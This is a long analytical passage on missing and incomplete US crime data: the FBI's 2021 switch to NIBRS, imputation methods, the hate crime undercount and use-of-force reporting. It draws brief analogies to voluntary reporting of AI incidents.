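The pattern of the gaps also suggests that most missing reports result from a lack of capacity. In his 2006 analysis, Maltz found more than 44,000 gaps in monthly reporting. The most common length was a single month, and 70 percent lasted ten months or less. An agency trying to hide its crime rate would presumably stop reporting for longer, and the big-city departments under the most public scrutiny were the ones with no gaps.

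Agencies' own accounts of their obstacles call for caution, since an agency that was hiding something would be unlikely to say so. Maltz also observed coverage decline slowly in some states as local agencies withdrew from the program, which looks more like a choice than a technical failure. Money, training and better software can help an agency that is unable to report, but they would do little to get reports from a police department or AI developer that is unwilling.

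## The 2021 change of format and the fall in coverage

On January 1, 2021, the FBI stopped accepting monthly crime totals and accepted only NIBRS records, and population coverage for the year fell to about 65 percent. Some of the missing departments may still have been counting crime. According to the Brennan Center's *Understanding the FBI's 2021 Crime Data* (2022), San Francisco, for example, still published its own figures but could not produce them in NIBRS format.

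### Thirty years of optional conversion

NIBRS grew out of a study that the FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics commissioned in the 1980s. When the FBI began collecting the new records in 1989, it let each agency choose which format to use.

The first conversions to NIBRS had already contributed to a fall in population coverage, from 96 percent in 1991 to its low in 1997. Maltz thought they probably also explained most of a steeper fall in arrest data, from 84 percent in 1992 to 68 percent in 1997. An agency whose new software could not produce the old totals could drop out of the old series before it was ready to join the new one. In 1999, 16 years before the FBI announced its deadline, Maltz also warned that missing data might become a greater problem under NIBRS because it had so many more categories and more complex definitions.

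Most agencies stayed with the old format. According to Gardner and colleagues, about 6,100 of roughly 18,000 agencies used NIBRS in 2012, and they served about 30 percent of the population. Only 18 of the NIBRS agencies policed cities of 250,000 or more people.

### From 400 agencies to all of them

In late 2012, the Bureau of Justice Statistics began a project to recruit 400 more agencies to NIBRS, which it had chosen by statistical sampling. They included the 72 largest agencies that were not yet using the system. Together with the existing NIBRS agencies, these 400 would have been enough to estimate the details of crime nationwide, and the rest of the country could have kept sending monthly totals.

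In December 2015 the FBI's advisory board endorsed a more ambitious goal, a complete switch by January 1, 2021, and the director approved the plan in February 2016. As the Council on Criminal Justice notes, the task was now to convert every police agency in the country, which meant more than 11,000 agencies instead of 400.

For three years the deadline had little visible effect. The Department of Justice counted 6,623 NIBRS agencies at the start of 2016 and 6,928 at the start of 2019, a gain of 305. Another 2,542 joined over the next two years, bringing the total to 9,470 when the old format closed.

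The FBI had expected to lose some agencies and, according to CNN's *The FBI released its crime report for 2021*, estimated when it announced the change that 75 percent would take part at first. In 2020, when agencies could use either format, 86 percent took part. The FBI surveyed police agencies in the spring of 2020 about whether they could meet the deadline, and told reporters that it kept the date "based on the results of the survey". The pandemic had just begun, and many departments soon had more urgent concerns than record-keeping.

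### What a department had to buy, change and learn

Many departments already recorded most of what NIBRS asks for, such as the victim's age, the weapon and the location. However, each kept these details in its own way, and the FBI needed them in standard codes. For a typical department, the change involved several steps:

- It bought a new records management system or paid its supplier to upgrade the old one.
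- The supplier adapted the software to the state's own version of the format, which meant waiting if the state had not yet written one.
- The department trained its staff. A manager at the San Diego sheriff's office told The Marshall Project that this meant almost everyone, from 911 operators to detectives.
- It sent test data and applied for certification. It had to show that no more than 4 percent of its submissions contained errors, and that it could correct and delete incidents it had already sent.

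Costs varied widely. The South Carolina department with the $200,000 quote had about 100 officers, so its new system could have cost about $2,000 per officer. The Marshall Project's *What Can FBI Data Say About Crime in 2021?* reports that San Francisco's police asked the city for nearly $14 million for a new system and staff, and expected to pay at least $4 million a year to run it. They did not plan to send data to the FBI until 2025.

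The work could also take longer than the FBI had suggested. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI told agencies in 2018 that the transition would take up to two years. An executive at CentralSquare, which sells records systems to local governments, told The Marshall Project that buying a system took 18 to 24 months and installing it another two to three years. By his figures, a department starting from nothing needed three and a half to five years, and it had just under five between the director's approval and the deadline. A department that relied on the FBI's estimate and started in 2019 could easily have missed the deadline.

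Most agencies report through a state program, and the state's system also needed certification, so some departments could not have met the deadline however much they spent. Seven state programs were not certified on January 1, 2021. Alaska, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New Mexico were certified later that year, and California and Florida in 2022. San Diego's police and sheriff reported directly to the FBI instead, but few other California agencies did. CNN found that only 2 percent of the state's more than 700 agencies sent any data for 2021. Two Florida agencies sent data for that year.

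### What federal help achieved

The $120 million in federal grants went to about 120 state programs and local agencies. The Bureau of Justice Statistics spent another $21 million on training, technical help and new estimation methods. San Francisco's request equaled more than a tenth of the grant money.

The grants did not ensure that an agency would be ready. Of the 93 agencies that the Department of Justice listed as receiving money directly, 64 had converted by January 2023. The list included 40 of the 72 largest agencies that the sampling plan had singled out, and 12 of those 40 missed the deadline. Without data on similar agencies that received no grant, it is hard to know how many of the 64 would have converted anyway.

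In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2022 webinar *Generating National Estimates of Crime Using NIBRS Data, Understanding the Transition*, Erica Smith, who oversaw the bureau's work on the transition, described agencies that had the money but were still delayed. Software suppliers and state programs ran late, and several large cities waited a long time for their councils or commissioners to let them spend grants they had already won. Officials had expected money and staffing to be the main obstacles.

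Smith said that very few of the agencies she had dealt with "just don't want to do this", and she defended the Los Angeles police against that charge. But she worked mostly with agencies that had applied for help, and a department with no interest in NIBRS would have had little reason to contact her. Her account is good evidence that willing agencies failed, but weaker evidence that nearly all the missing agencies were willing.

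### How far coverage fell

Published figures for 2021 range from 52 to 66 percent. They differ mainly because they measure different things at different times.

| Figure for 2021 | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | Agencies the FBI counted when it withheld quarterly figures (9,881 of 18,818) | Congressional Research Service |
| 61% | Agencies that had sent any data by February 7, 2022 (11,531 of 18,818) | The Marshall Project |
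| 66% | Residents served by NIBRS agencies as of June 2022 | Gardner and colleagues |
| 62.7% | Agencies in the FBI's final count (11,794 of 18,806) | FBI |
| 64.8% | Residents served by those 11,794 agencies | FBI |
| 52% | Agencies that sent all twelve months | CNN |
| 66.4% | Agencies after late reports, January 2023 (12,742 of 19,203) | Department of Justice |

Both figures are near 66 percent by coincidence, since one is a share of residents and the other a share of agencies. The June 2022 figure probably also includes agencies that joined too late to send data for 2021. The best figure for population coverage in the published 2021 statistics is 64.8 percent. Even that overstates coverage, since the Brennan Center found that agencies with a full year of data served just over half the population.

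About 117 million people lived in places whose police submitted no data by the deadline. About half of them were in California and Florida, which together have some 61 million residents. Gardner and colleagues list nine large jurisdictions, serving 19.7 million people, that had not converted to the new format by mid-2022: Los Angeles, Los Angeles County and San Jose; Miami-Dade, Hillsborough and Orange counties in Florida; and New York City with Nassau and Suffolk counties. According to KSL's *FBI finds US crime rate steady in 2021, but data incomplete*, the New York police said the new requirements had left them unable to file by the deadline, but did not specify why.

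NIBRS had also become the only way to report hate crimes, so New York, Los Angeles and Miami were missing from that count too, as ASIS International's *FBI Hate Crimes Report Plagued by Lack of Data* describes.

### The figures the FBI withheld

The FBI had begun publishing quarterly crime figures in 2020, but it would make national estimates only if at least 60 percent of agencies took part. Participation was below 60 percent in every quarter of 2021. It was still too low in early 2022, when 10,578 of 18,769 agencies (56 percent) sent data, according to *FBI Doesn't Issue Crime Data for Fifth Consecutive Quarter*, a news brief from the National Criminal Justice Association. The FBI still released figures for individual cities of 100,000 or more people.

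An expert interviewed by Time magazine called the 60 percent threshold "pretty arbitrary". The criticism seems fair, because a rule that counts agencies gives a village department the same weight as the New York police, so participation could pass 60 percent with most of the country's big cities missing. The final count for 2021 was 62.7 percent, but the FBI still judged the data insufficient for its usual national trends.

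In 2022, an FBI spokesperson told The Marshall Project that estimates from about 65 percent of agencies would give "a nationally representative depiction" of crime. A few months later, just before publication in October, an FBI official said at a Bureau of Justice Statistics webinar that participation was statistically too low to be nationally representative. The FBI published modeled estimates with margins of error and left the usual national tables out of its main report. James Lynch, a former director of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, said that statisticians were used to 5 or 10 percent of the data being missing. He said of making an estimate with 35 percent missing, "that's not malpractice necessarily, but you don't want to do that."

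### Should the FBI have kept both formats?

The criminologist Richard Rosenfeld argued that the FBI could have avoided the crisis by accepting the old totals until enough agencies had switched. In his view, the FBI refused because it assumed that agencies with a choice would not hurry to switch, but he told The Marshall Project that they didn't hurry anyway.

The FBI had some reason for that assumption. Only a third of agencies had converted in more than two decades while it was optional, and the pace picked up only as the deadline approached, so a deadline that nobody believed in might have achieved much less.

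Events after the deadline support Rosenfeld's position. For the 2022 data year, the FBI again accepted monthly totals from agencies that had not converted, so that it could publish nationally representative figures. Agencies kept converting even though the old format was still open, and the number using NIBRS rose from 13,293 in 2022 to 15,099 in 2025. Some of those agencies had probably signed contracts when they believed the old format was closed for good, so the deadline may explain part of the increase. But the FBI could have set the same deadline and still accepted the old totals from agencies that missed it.

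Because reporting was voluntary, the FBI could pressure agencies mainly by refusing their data, and each refusal left a gap in its own record. A voluntary AI clearinghouse would face the same problem if it replaced a short reporting form with a longer one. It would be safer to keep accepting the short form until most developers had adopted the new one, even if that meant maintaining two sets of records.

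### The recovery

| Data year | Population covered by NIBRS | Covered by summary reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.8% | not accepted | 64.8% |
| 2022 | 76.9% | 16.6% | 93.5% |
| 2024 | 87.2% | 8.4% | 95.6% |
| 2025 | 89.5% | 6.7% | 96.2% |

Coverage rose by 28.7 percentage points from 2021 to 2022. According to figures in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Crime in the Nation, 2022*, growth in NIBRS accounted for 12.1 of those points and the reopening of the old format for the rest. If the FBI had not reopened the old format, coverage for 2022 would have been about 77 percent, still well below its level before the 2021 change.

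Since then, the departments that switched to NIBRS have tended to be large. The number of agencies using the old format fell only from 2,431 in 2022 to 1,976 in 2025, but the population they serve fell from 55 million to 23 million. The New York and Los Angeles police have begun sending NIBRS data. The agencies still using the old format serve an average of about 11,600 people.

The criminologist Kaplan predicted in 2022 that agency participation in NIBRS would not reach 80 percent until at least 2025. In 2025 it was 77.2 percent, 36 years after the FBI began collecting NIBRS records and almost five years after it had planned to complete the switch.

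An agency can also convert to NIBRS without supplying much of the detail that justified the change. Smith said in 2022 that some agencies were submitting data with many fields marked "unknown". Castellano (2026), in *Journalists and Researchers*, a guide for users of the data, warns that NIBRS has contained errors and that information is often missing.

### A year that does not compare

Late reports have filled only part of the gap for 2021. Agencies can submit NIBRS data for past years, and by January 2023 the number with 2021 data was 948 higher than the published count. But in August 2026 the FBI still noted on its 20-year crime tables that the 2021 estimates fall below a statistically acceptable level and "are not comparable to other yearly estimates".

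In those tables, the national robbery rate falls from 71.2 per 100,000 people in 2020 to 56.3 in 2021, then rises to 67.2 in 2022. A reader who missed the warning would see a 21 percent fall followed by a 19 percent rise. The FBI's 2022 report, using a different set of estimates, had put the increase in robberies from 2021 to 2022 at 1.3 percent. The dip in the later tables is probably an artifact of the missing data, since robbery is concentrated in big cities and several of the biggest were absent.

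Whether the overall violent crime rate rose or fell from 2021 to 2022 depends on the edition of the FBI's figures. The 2022 report shows a fall from 377.6 to 369.8 per 100,000. Adding up the rates for the four violent offenses in the 2026 tables gives a rise from 370.6 to 389.5. The FBI revised its figures for both years between the two editions, so the weak 2021 data explain only part of the reversal.

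Murder is easier to check because other organizations count it. The FBI's modeled estimate, published in October 2022, showed murders rising 4.3 percent in 2021. That was close to the 5 percent increase the Council on Criminal Justice found in a set of large cities and the 5.7 percent Asher's firm found in a wider survey of cities. In the FBI's 20-year tables, however, the murder rate fell from 6.6 to 6.5 that year. Murders had risen by nearly 30 percent in 2020, the largest annual increase the FBI had recorded, which made a reliable trend for 2021 especially important.

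The statistician Sharon Lohr dealt with the problem by leaving the FBI's 2021 figures out of her annual review and relying instead on death records for homicide and a national survey of victims for other violence. She could do this because the country had other measures of violent crime that did not depend on police departments' software. *Crime Statistics 2022* (Lohr, 2023) included the FBI's numbers again, after the FBI had resumed accepting the old format.

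## How the FBI estimates crime where reports are missing

The FBI's national crime totals include estimates for places whose police sent no data, a practice statisticians call imputation. The estimated share is small in most years, but the agencies that sent no data for 2021 served about a third of the population.

### Two rules from 1958

The traditional procedure, which Maltz documented, has two rules. Which one applies depends on how many months of data an agency sent.

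If the agency sent at least three months, the FBI assumes that the missing months were like the reported ones and scales up the total:

estimated crimes for the year = reported crimes × 12/N

Here N is the number of months reported. A town that reports 60 burglaries in eight months gets an estimate of 60 × 12/8 = 90 for the year.

If the agency sent two months or fewer, the FBI ignores whatever it sent and gives it the crime rate of similar agencies:

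estimated crimes for the year = agency's population × crime rate of similar agencies

"Similar" agencies are those in the same state and population group that reported all twelve months. The groups are broad. One covers cities of 10,000 to 24,999 people, and another covers all cities of 250,000 or more. If a town of 10,000 people filed no reports and its group had 300 burglaries per 100,000 people, its estimate is 10,000 × 300/100,000 = 30 burglaries. If a state has no comparable agency, the FBI uses the rate for the surrounding region, such as New England.

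The three-month cutoff can change an estimate greatly. Suppose the town with 60 burglaries in eight months also has 10,000 people and belongs to the same group. The FBI would estimate 90 burglaries for the year. If the town had reported only two of those months, with 15 burglaries, the FBI would have set that data aside and estimated 30. Two FBI staff members suggested estimating each missing month separately, which would make the cutoff unnecessary.

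Neither rule covers agencies with no assigned population, such as most university and state police. If a university police department doesn't report for half the year, the FBI adds no estimate for the missing months.

### How the assumptions fail

Scaling by 12/N works if crime is spread evenly over the year. Maltz gives the example of a resort town that reports only during the tourist season, when it has more officers and more crime. Suppose a town has 15 burglaries in each of four summer months and 3 in each of the other eight, or 84 in all. The estimate is 60 × 12/4 = 180 if the town reports only the summer months, and 24 × 12/8 = 36 if it reports only the other eight.

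The rule also requires a correct value for N, which the FBI's files do not always make clear. Targonski's *A Comparison of Imputation Methodologies in the Offenses-Known Uniform Crime Reports* (2011) examined the monthly records of more than 17,000 agencies from 1977 to 2000. At various times in the 1990s, Birmingham, Alabama, sent its figures quarterly, twice a year or once a year. An agency that reports once a year can appear to have missed eleven months and then recorded an unusually high number of crimes in December. Other agencies filed forms showing no crime in months when they would normally have recorded dozens of offenses. Targonski treated a zero as missing data if the agency averaged at least 20 serious crimes a month. The records also contained implausible counts, such as the 9,999 assaults that Durango, Colorado, apparently reported in September 1993.

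The rule for silent agencies assumes that whether an agency reports is unrelated to how much crime it has. Maltz points out that some agencies may not report because they have little to report, in which case the FBI assigns them too much crime. If silent towns have 240 burglaries per 100,000 people instead of the estimated 300, the FBI assigns 30 burglaries to each town of 10,000 that had 24. These errors all run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when the towns are added together. The FBI could also assign too little crime, since a department might stop reporting because rising crime has left it short of staff.

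To check the FBI's estimates, Maltz proposed collecting local reports from a random sample of police departments that send the FBI no data. These departments usually still have to account for their work to the local governments that fund them, so researchers could compare the real figures in those reports with the estimates.

The rules also cannot correct for crimes that reporting agencies leave out. According to the Real-Time Crime Index, arson is so underreported that the FBI does not estimate a national total. Using neighboring towns' arson rates to estimate arson in a town that sent no reports would repeat the neighbors' undercount.

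### Testing the estimates

These errors affect the national total more when more data is missing. Suppose agencies that don't report have a fifth less crime per person than the FBI assumes. The national total is then about 1 percent too high if those agencies serve 5 percent of the population, and about 7.5 percent too high if they serve 35 percent.

According to Maltz, people who worked with the data in 1999 assumed that estimation changed the national total by at most 1 or 2 percent, but nobody had measured the effect. He later found that between 4 and 16 percent of the population was missing from the data each year from 1960 to 2002, counting each missing month as a twelfth of a year. With 16 percent missing, the national total would be off by 2 percent if the real crime rates of the agencies that didn't report differed from the rates assigned to them by only about an eighth. The assumption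 was therefore optimistic for years with that much missing data, though reasonable for years with little.

Lynch and Jarvis (2008), in *Missing data and imputation in the Uniform Crime Reports*, objected that Maltz had focused on individual agencies and months, when the program's main purpose was to produce annual national figures. They examined how missing data and the FBI's estimates affected national crime figures and their year-to-year changes. Maltz had already conceded much of this in 1999, when he wrote that the FBI's methods worked well for national and state rates.

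Separating the level of crime from its change is useful because some errors largely cancel out in a trend. If the same agencies fail to report two years in a row, and the FBI overestimates their crime by the same proportion each time, the percentage change will be nearly right even though both totals are too high. The trend is more likely to be wrong when the set of agencies that don't report changes, as it did in 2021.

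Targonski tested the FBI's rules on agencies with ten years of complete records. He deleted runs of months that matched the lengths of real gaps, about three runs per agency. He then estimated the deleted months in two ways and compared the results with the true figures, repeating the exercise five times.

One way was the FBI's, and the other, which Maltz had recommended, used each agency's own history. If an agency reported at least three months but not the full year, the own-history method compares the reported months with the same months a year earlier. In Targonski's example, an agency recorded 45 crimes in nine months of 1999 and 39 in the same nine months of 1998, a ratio of 1.15. The method multiplies each missing month's 1998 figure by that ratio, so a May with 4 crimes in 1998 becomes 4.6 in 1999. This would be right for the resort town if its seasonal pattern were the same every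 year. For an agency that reported fewer than three months, the method adjusts the previous year's total by the change in crime at similar agencies.

The own-history method reduced the total error by 28 percent, but the improvement came entirely from long gaps:

| Length of gap | Total error, FBI method | Total error, own-history method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 months | 472,000 crimes | 481,000 crimes |
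| 10 to 12 months | 346,000 crimes | 107,000 crimes |
| All gaps | 818,000 crimes | 588,000 crimes |

These figures add up every agency's errors without letting overestimates offset underestimates, so the errors in the national totals would be smaller. For gaps of up to nine months, the FBI's simple scaling did about as well as the more elaborate method. For longer gaps, where the FBI mostly ignores an agency's own data, the agency's figure from the previous year was far more useful than its neighbors' figures.

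The improvement was also larger in cities of 250,000 or more people (34 percent) than in cities under 10,000 (9 percent). The larger gain would have had little practical effect before 2021, because the largest cities rarely missed a report.

Every agency in Targonski's test had reported consistently for ten years, and he chose which months to treat as missing. His results therefore cannot show how well either method works for agencies that stop reporting because something about them is different. An agency that has never reported also has no past reports to use.

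### County figures and the right-to-carry dispute

The FBI publishes estimates only for states and the nation. The National Archive of Criminal Justice Data fills gaps in its county files, because one agency that doesn't report can distort a county's figures.

Until the 1993 data, the archive gave any agency with less than six months of reports the crime rate of the rest of its county. Suppose a county has 100 burglaries in a town of 10,000 people and 20 in a rural area of 10,000 people covered by the sheriff. If the sheriff stops reporting, the archive doubles the town's figure and gets 200. Burglary appears to have risen by two-thirds, although the true total is still 120. The extra 80 burglaries would hardly affect the national total, and an error in the other direction somewhere else might offset them.

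The archive used essentially the FBI's rules from the 1994 data onward. The figures for a county with missing reports could therefore change between 1993 and 1994 just because the calculation had changed.

Researchers used county data to study right-to-carry laws, which require officials to give a concealed-handgun permit to anyone who meets set criteria. John Lott did the best-known work, and his book *More Guns, Less Crime* argued that the laws reduced violent crime. In 2002, Maltz and Targonski responded that county crime data "should not be used, especially in policy studies" until there were better methods of filling the gaps. Lott and a co-author responded in 2003, and Maltz and Targonski replied.

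Maltz argued that nobody knew whether the effects in these studies were larger than the errors in the data. In Mississippi, the worst case, he calculated the share of residents missing from the data for every county in every month from 1960 to 2002. At least 20 percent of residents were missing in more than three-quarters of these county-months, and at least 60 percent were missing in more than half.

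Gaps that occur at random mostly add noise and make a real effect harder to detect. Errors can make an ineffective law look effective only if they coincide with the law in some way. That could easily happen, because reporting problems often affect a whole state at once and gun laws also vary by state. In a study that included both 1993 and 1994, the archive's change of rules could also look like the effect of a law passed at about that time. Maltz's objection does not prove that Lott was wrong, but it does mean that the usual statistical tests, which ignore such errors, make the findings look more certain than they are.

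Jacob Kaplan's *County-Level Data* also rejects filled-in county figures for most crime research. Measures for Justice's *Tackling the Problem of Missing Data* tries multiple imputation, a technique that fills each gap several times with different plausible values. The spread of the results gives researchers some idea of how much their conclusions depend on guesses.

### Weighting the agencies that report

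The newer estimates, which began with the 2021 data, use the detailed incident records in NIBRS. The research institute RTI International produces the estimates for the FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics. *NIBRS Estimation and Extract File Creation Methodology Report* (Berzofsky, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for the 2023 data.

The three-month cutoff remains, but the methods used on either side of it have changed. If an agency sent three to eleven months of data, the statisticians find a similar "donor" agency and copy its incident records into the missing months. Copying whole records supplies details such as the weapon and the victim's age as well as the number of crimes. The statisticians also replace months with suspiciously low counts.

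The statisticians drop any agency that sent less than three months of data and give extra weight to the remaining agencies. An agency with a weight of 3 represents itself and two others, so each of its incidents counts three times. For the national estimates, they sort agencies into 15 groups by size and type. Within each group, they set the weights so that totals for seven major offenses match those in the older summary series.

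Suppose the reporting cities in one group recorded 200 robberies, and the summary series gives 300 for the whole group. In the simplest case, each reporting city gets a weight of 1.5. If 40 of the 200 robberies involved a knife, the estimate for the whole group is 60 knife robberies. The summary series largely determines the total, and the incident records supply the details it lacks.

The estimates can therefore be no better than the summary series, which also has gaps. When an agency reports in neither format, the statisticians estimate its summary figures from its past reports or from similar agencies. The series probably depended much more on such estimates for 2021, when the FBI accepted no summary reports.

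Each new estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure 95 percent of the time. The statisticians calculate it in two steps:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

95% confidence interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(mean squared error)

Variance measures how much the estimate would change if a different set of agencies had reported. Bias is error that consistently pushes the estimate up or down. Statisticians can assume that bias is zero in a survey that picks people at random, but these agencies were not a random sample. Some had chosen to join NIBRS and federal officials had recruited others, as Erica Smith explained at the Bureau of Justice Statistics webinar in 2022.

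The statisticians can't calculate the true bias without the missing data. Instead, they make a second estimate from different information, including the number of police officers and the makeup of the local population, and use the gap between the two estimates in place of the bias. This is a sensible check, but if agencies that don't report have less crime for a reason that neither method captures, both estimates will be too high, the gap will be small, and the interval will be too narrow.

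For 2023, the method estimated 1,298,843 violent crimes nationally, with an interval from 1,265,917 to 1,331,769, or about 2.5 percent either way. Estimates for smaller areas could be much less accurate. Berzofsky and colleagues compared their murder estimates with the summary series in two federal court districts. The estimate was 0.65 percent below the summary figure in the district where reporting agencies covered 91.9 percent of the population, and 48 percent above it in the district where they covered 60.3 percent.

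The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics withhold some estimates where reports are missing. If coverage in an area is below 80 percent, they withhold any estimate whose root mean squared error is at least 30 percent of its value. They also withhold every estimate for a state if an agency serving at least a tenth of its residents is missing from the data.

### What the method gave for 2021

The new method produced violent and property crime estimates for more than 80 percent of states in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Violent Crime Trends, 1990-2021* reports that estimated robberies nationwide fell 8.2 percent from 2020, which was the main reason the estimate for violent crime as a whole fell. Estimated murders rose. None of these changes was statistically significant, meaning the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change.

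In *Crime in the Nation* (2022), the FBI concluded from this that "crime remained consistent". The estimates alone did not justify that conclusion, because the method could not detect an 8 percent fall in robberies. Lohr (2022), in *Up, Down, or Sideways*, pointed out that so much data was missing that only a huge change would have counted as significant.

Other evidence was needed to check the FBI's conclusions. For most violent crime, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' national survey of victims supported them, as it also found no significant change in the rate. But the FBI's conclusion about murder was wrong. Preliminary figures from death records, which Lohr cites, show that homicides rose from 24,584 in 2020 to 25,987 in 2021. The FBI had also estimated an increase, but its estimate was too uncertain to confirm one.

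Lohr also complained that the published documents lacked the detail an outside researcher would need to reproduce the estimates. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had published an introduction to the method in August 2022, and Smith said that fuller technical reports were on the way. At the same webinar, she said she expected that estimates would always be needed, because there had always been agencies that failed to report for all or part of a year.

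### Four conditions for estimation

Estimating what non-reporting organizations would have reported first requires an up-to-date list of those that should report, which the public AI incident databases lack. Targonski's files had 5.8 million entries, one per agency per month. About 16 percent were reports that were actually missing. Another 12 percent were for months when the agency did not exist, and 7 percent were for months when another agency was reporting for it. Treating all of these as missing reports would have greatly inflated the crime estimates.

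Each organization on the roster also needs a measure of size that is related to the number of events it would report. For police, this is usually the population they serve. Berzofsky and colleagues use student and staff numbers for campus police, who have no residents of their own. For state police, Maltz suggested adjusting the previous year's figure by the change in crime across the state.

Estimation also requires enough similar organizations that do report. A village that doesn't report has hundreds of counterparts, but no other American city is similar enough to New York to stand in for it. When a large agency misses a year, its past reports can help, but they become less useful the longer it goes without reporting.

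Finally, the events have to be fairly common. If similar towns average 30 burglaries a year, a single town's count will typically vary by five or six through chance alone, so an estimate of 30 is still informative. At 6.5 murders per 100,000 people, a town of 10,000 would average 0.65 murders a year, but the actual count is usually zero or one. Scaling up a partial year makes this worse, because one murder in three months becomes four for the year. Across a hundred such towns, the expected total is 65 murders, and it would typically vary by only about eight. Rare events can therefore be estimated for a large group of similar organizations, but hardly at all for a single one.

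## What participating agencies leave out: hate crimes, use of force and deaths in custody

Police agencies serving 95.3 percent of the population took part in the FBI's hate crime collection in 2025 and reported 10,881 incidents. The latest estimate from a national survey of crime victims is 305,390 hate crime victimizations in 2019.

The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain all of it. Despite the high population coverage, the capture rate for hate crime (the share of all hate crimes that end up in the record) is probably very low.

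### Two counts of hate crime

The Hate Crime Statistics Act of 1990 required the Department of Justice to collect national figures on hate crimes, but police agencies can decline to take part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data on Hate Crimes in the United States* (2025), the first officer to respond looks for any sign of bias based on race, ethnicity, religion, disability, sexual orientation, gender or gender identity, and an investigator then reviews the facts. The agency should report a hate crime to the FBI only if the evidence would lead a reasonable person to conclude that bias motivated the offender, at least in part.

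The National Crime Victimization Survey relies on interviews rather than police records. Twice a year, interviewers ask everyone aged 12 or older in a representative sample of households about crimes, whether or not they reported them to the police. The survey's annual reports go back to 1973, and it has covered hate crime since 2003. It counts a crime as a hate crime if the victim believes bias was the motive and either the offender used hate language or left hate symbols, or the police confirmed the motive.

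For 2019, the FBI's data contained about 7,300 hate crime incidents with 8,800 victims, or about 3 percent of the survey's figure. This is not a true capture rate, because the survey has a looser standard of proof and probably includes cases that an investigator would reject. But the FBI's count also includes murders, vandalism and crimes against businesses and religious institutions, which the survey leaves out. Even if nine out of ten cases in the survey failed the police standard, the FBI's 8,800 victims would equal less than a third of the remaining cases.

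The survey produces no state or local hate crime figures, so a mayor cannot use it to check her own police department. Hate crimes are also rare, so few turn up in any sample. The Bureau of Justice Statistics averages two years of data for some of its estimates and warns that its 2005 figure for aggravated assaults is unreliable. Results can also be slow to appear. The bureau released *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, its general report on the survey, in September 2025, but three months later the latest hate crime estimate was still for 2019.

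### Where the reports are lost

Victims did not report an average of 42 percent of violent hate crimes to the police from 2015 to 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some feared retaliation or distrusted the police, and some gay and transgender victims feared exposure. A study of 2014 survey data found that the odds of a victim going to the police were 17 percent lower for violent hate crimes than for other violent crimes, after adjusting for differences such as the victim's race and the weapon. The most common reason victims gave for not calling the police was that they had told another official.

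Police agencies also fail to record many of the cases they do hear about. A rough calculation for 2019 shows how large this loss could be, assuming that victims reported all hate crimes as often as violent ones:

| Hate crimes in 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Victimizations, estimated from the survey | 305,390 |
| Victimizations known to police, if victims reported 58 percent | about 177,000 |
| Victims in the FBI's data | about 8,800 |

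On these figures, about 128,000 cases dropped out of the count before the police heard of them and about 168,000 afterward. The second number includes cases in which the police had good reason to doubt the motive, and others in which the victim reported an assault but never mentioned the slur that came with it. Still, such cases are very unlikely to account for nearly all of the 168,000.

Checks of police files have found hate crimes that officers failed to classify as such. Researchers at Northeastern University reread assault reports from seven agencies. Bias had clearly motivated up to 3 percent of each agency's assaults, or up to 8 percent including ambiguous cases, though some agencies had missed none. Even a small error rate matters because assault is so common. Agencies using NIBRS reported 3.3 million assault incidents in 2025. If 1 percent were unrecognized hate crimes, that would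 be 33,000, three times the FBI's count of all hate crimes. Seven agencies can't represent the whole country, but a second study, of all crimes in four agencies' 2008 records, also found undercounting to be the most common error.

Some of these cases are hard to classify. Two drivers might argue over a collision until one attacks the other while shouting racial slurs, so that race may have motivated the assault even though it didn't start the argument. A robber might choose men leaving a gay bar because he expects them not to call the police, but say nothing that reveals his reason. Few states require training in recognizing such crimes. State law can add to the confusion, because some states' hate crime laws do not cover gender identity, which the federal definition includes.

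Agencies that do not take part account for the smallest loss. In 2025, they served 4.7 percent of the population. If they had reported hate crimes at the same rate as participating agencies, the national count would have risen by about 540 incidents, which would have closed very little of the gap with the survey.

### Zero reports and silence

Most agencies in the hate crime collection file only zero reports, which they can submit monthly in NIBRS or quarterly in the summary format. From 1996 to 2024, an average of 84 percent of participating agencies reported no hate crimes in a given year. About a third of all agencies did not participate, so out of every 100 agencies, roughly 56 reported zero hate crimes and 11 reported at least one.

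A report of zero hate crimes can mean that none occurred, that no victim came forward, or that officers did not recognize a crime as a hate crime. A missing report could mean any of these, or that the agency had hate crimes on file and did not submit them. Some agencies that submit no reports, such as airport police, may rarely handle such cases.

Critics see the many zeros as evidence of underreporting. Whether they are right depends on how common hate crime is. At the rate in the FBI's 2025 data, a town of 10,000 people would have one incident about every three years, so a zero in a given year would be normal. At the survey's 2019 rate, the same town would have about nine victimizations a year and its police would hear of about five, so repeated zeros would be very unlikely. Hate crimes are not spread evenly, and many small towns may have none, but the zeros look much less plausible if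 the survey is even roughly right.

The advantage of a zero report over no report is that an auditor can check it against the agency's case files, as the Northeastern researchers did with assaults. A zero report commits a named agency to a statement about a particular period.

The FBI does not estimate hate crimes for agencies that send no data, because the numbers are so small that the estimates could be badly wrong. These agencies therefore add nothing to the national total, just as if they had reported zero hate crimes. Readers who take the total as a count for the whole country unknowingly assume that these agencies had none.

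Year-to-year comparisons are somewhat safer, because the FBI limits them to agencies with at least six months of data in common. Among those agencies, incidents fell 7 percent, from 11,404 in 2024 to 10,606 in 2025. But Asher notes in *Reported Hate Crimes Likely Fell in 2025* that the count can also change because victims report more or less often or because police classify crimes differently. In his example, New Jersey agencies reported 50 hate crimes with "cyberspace" as the location in 2024, and the rest of the country reported 108. New Jersey has less than 3 percent of the country's population, so its police are probably recording online hate crimes that other departments do not.

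### Reports on an agency's own use of force

In 2019, the FBI began collecting voluntary reports from police agencies on their own officers' use of force, through the National Use-of-Force Data Collection. HSToday reported that major police organizations had asked for the collection because no national figures existed.

The use-of-force collection covers any use of force by an officer that kills or seriously injures someone, and any time an officer fires a gun at or toward a person. An agency with no such events in a month is supposed to file a zero report. According to the FBI's *Part B. Statistical Methods*, a filing about the collection, each incident report has 41 questions, and a supervisor or investigator usually answers them, rarely the officer who used the force.

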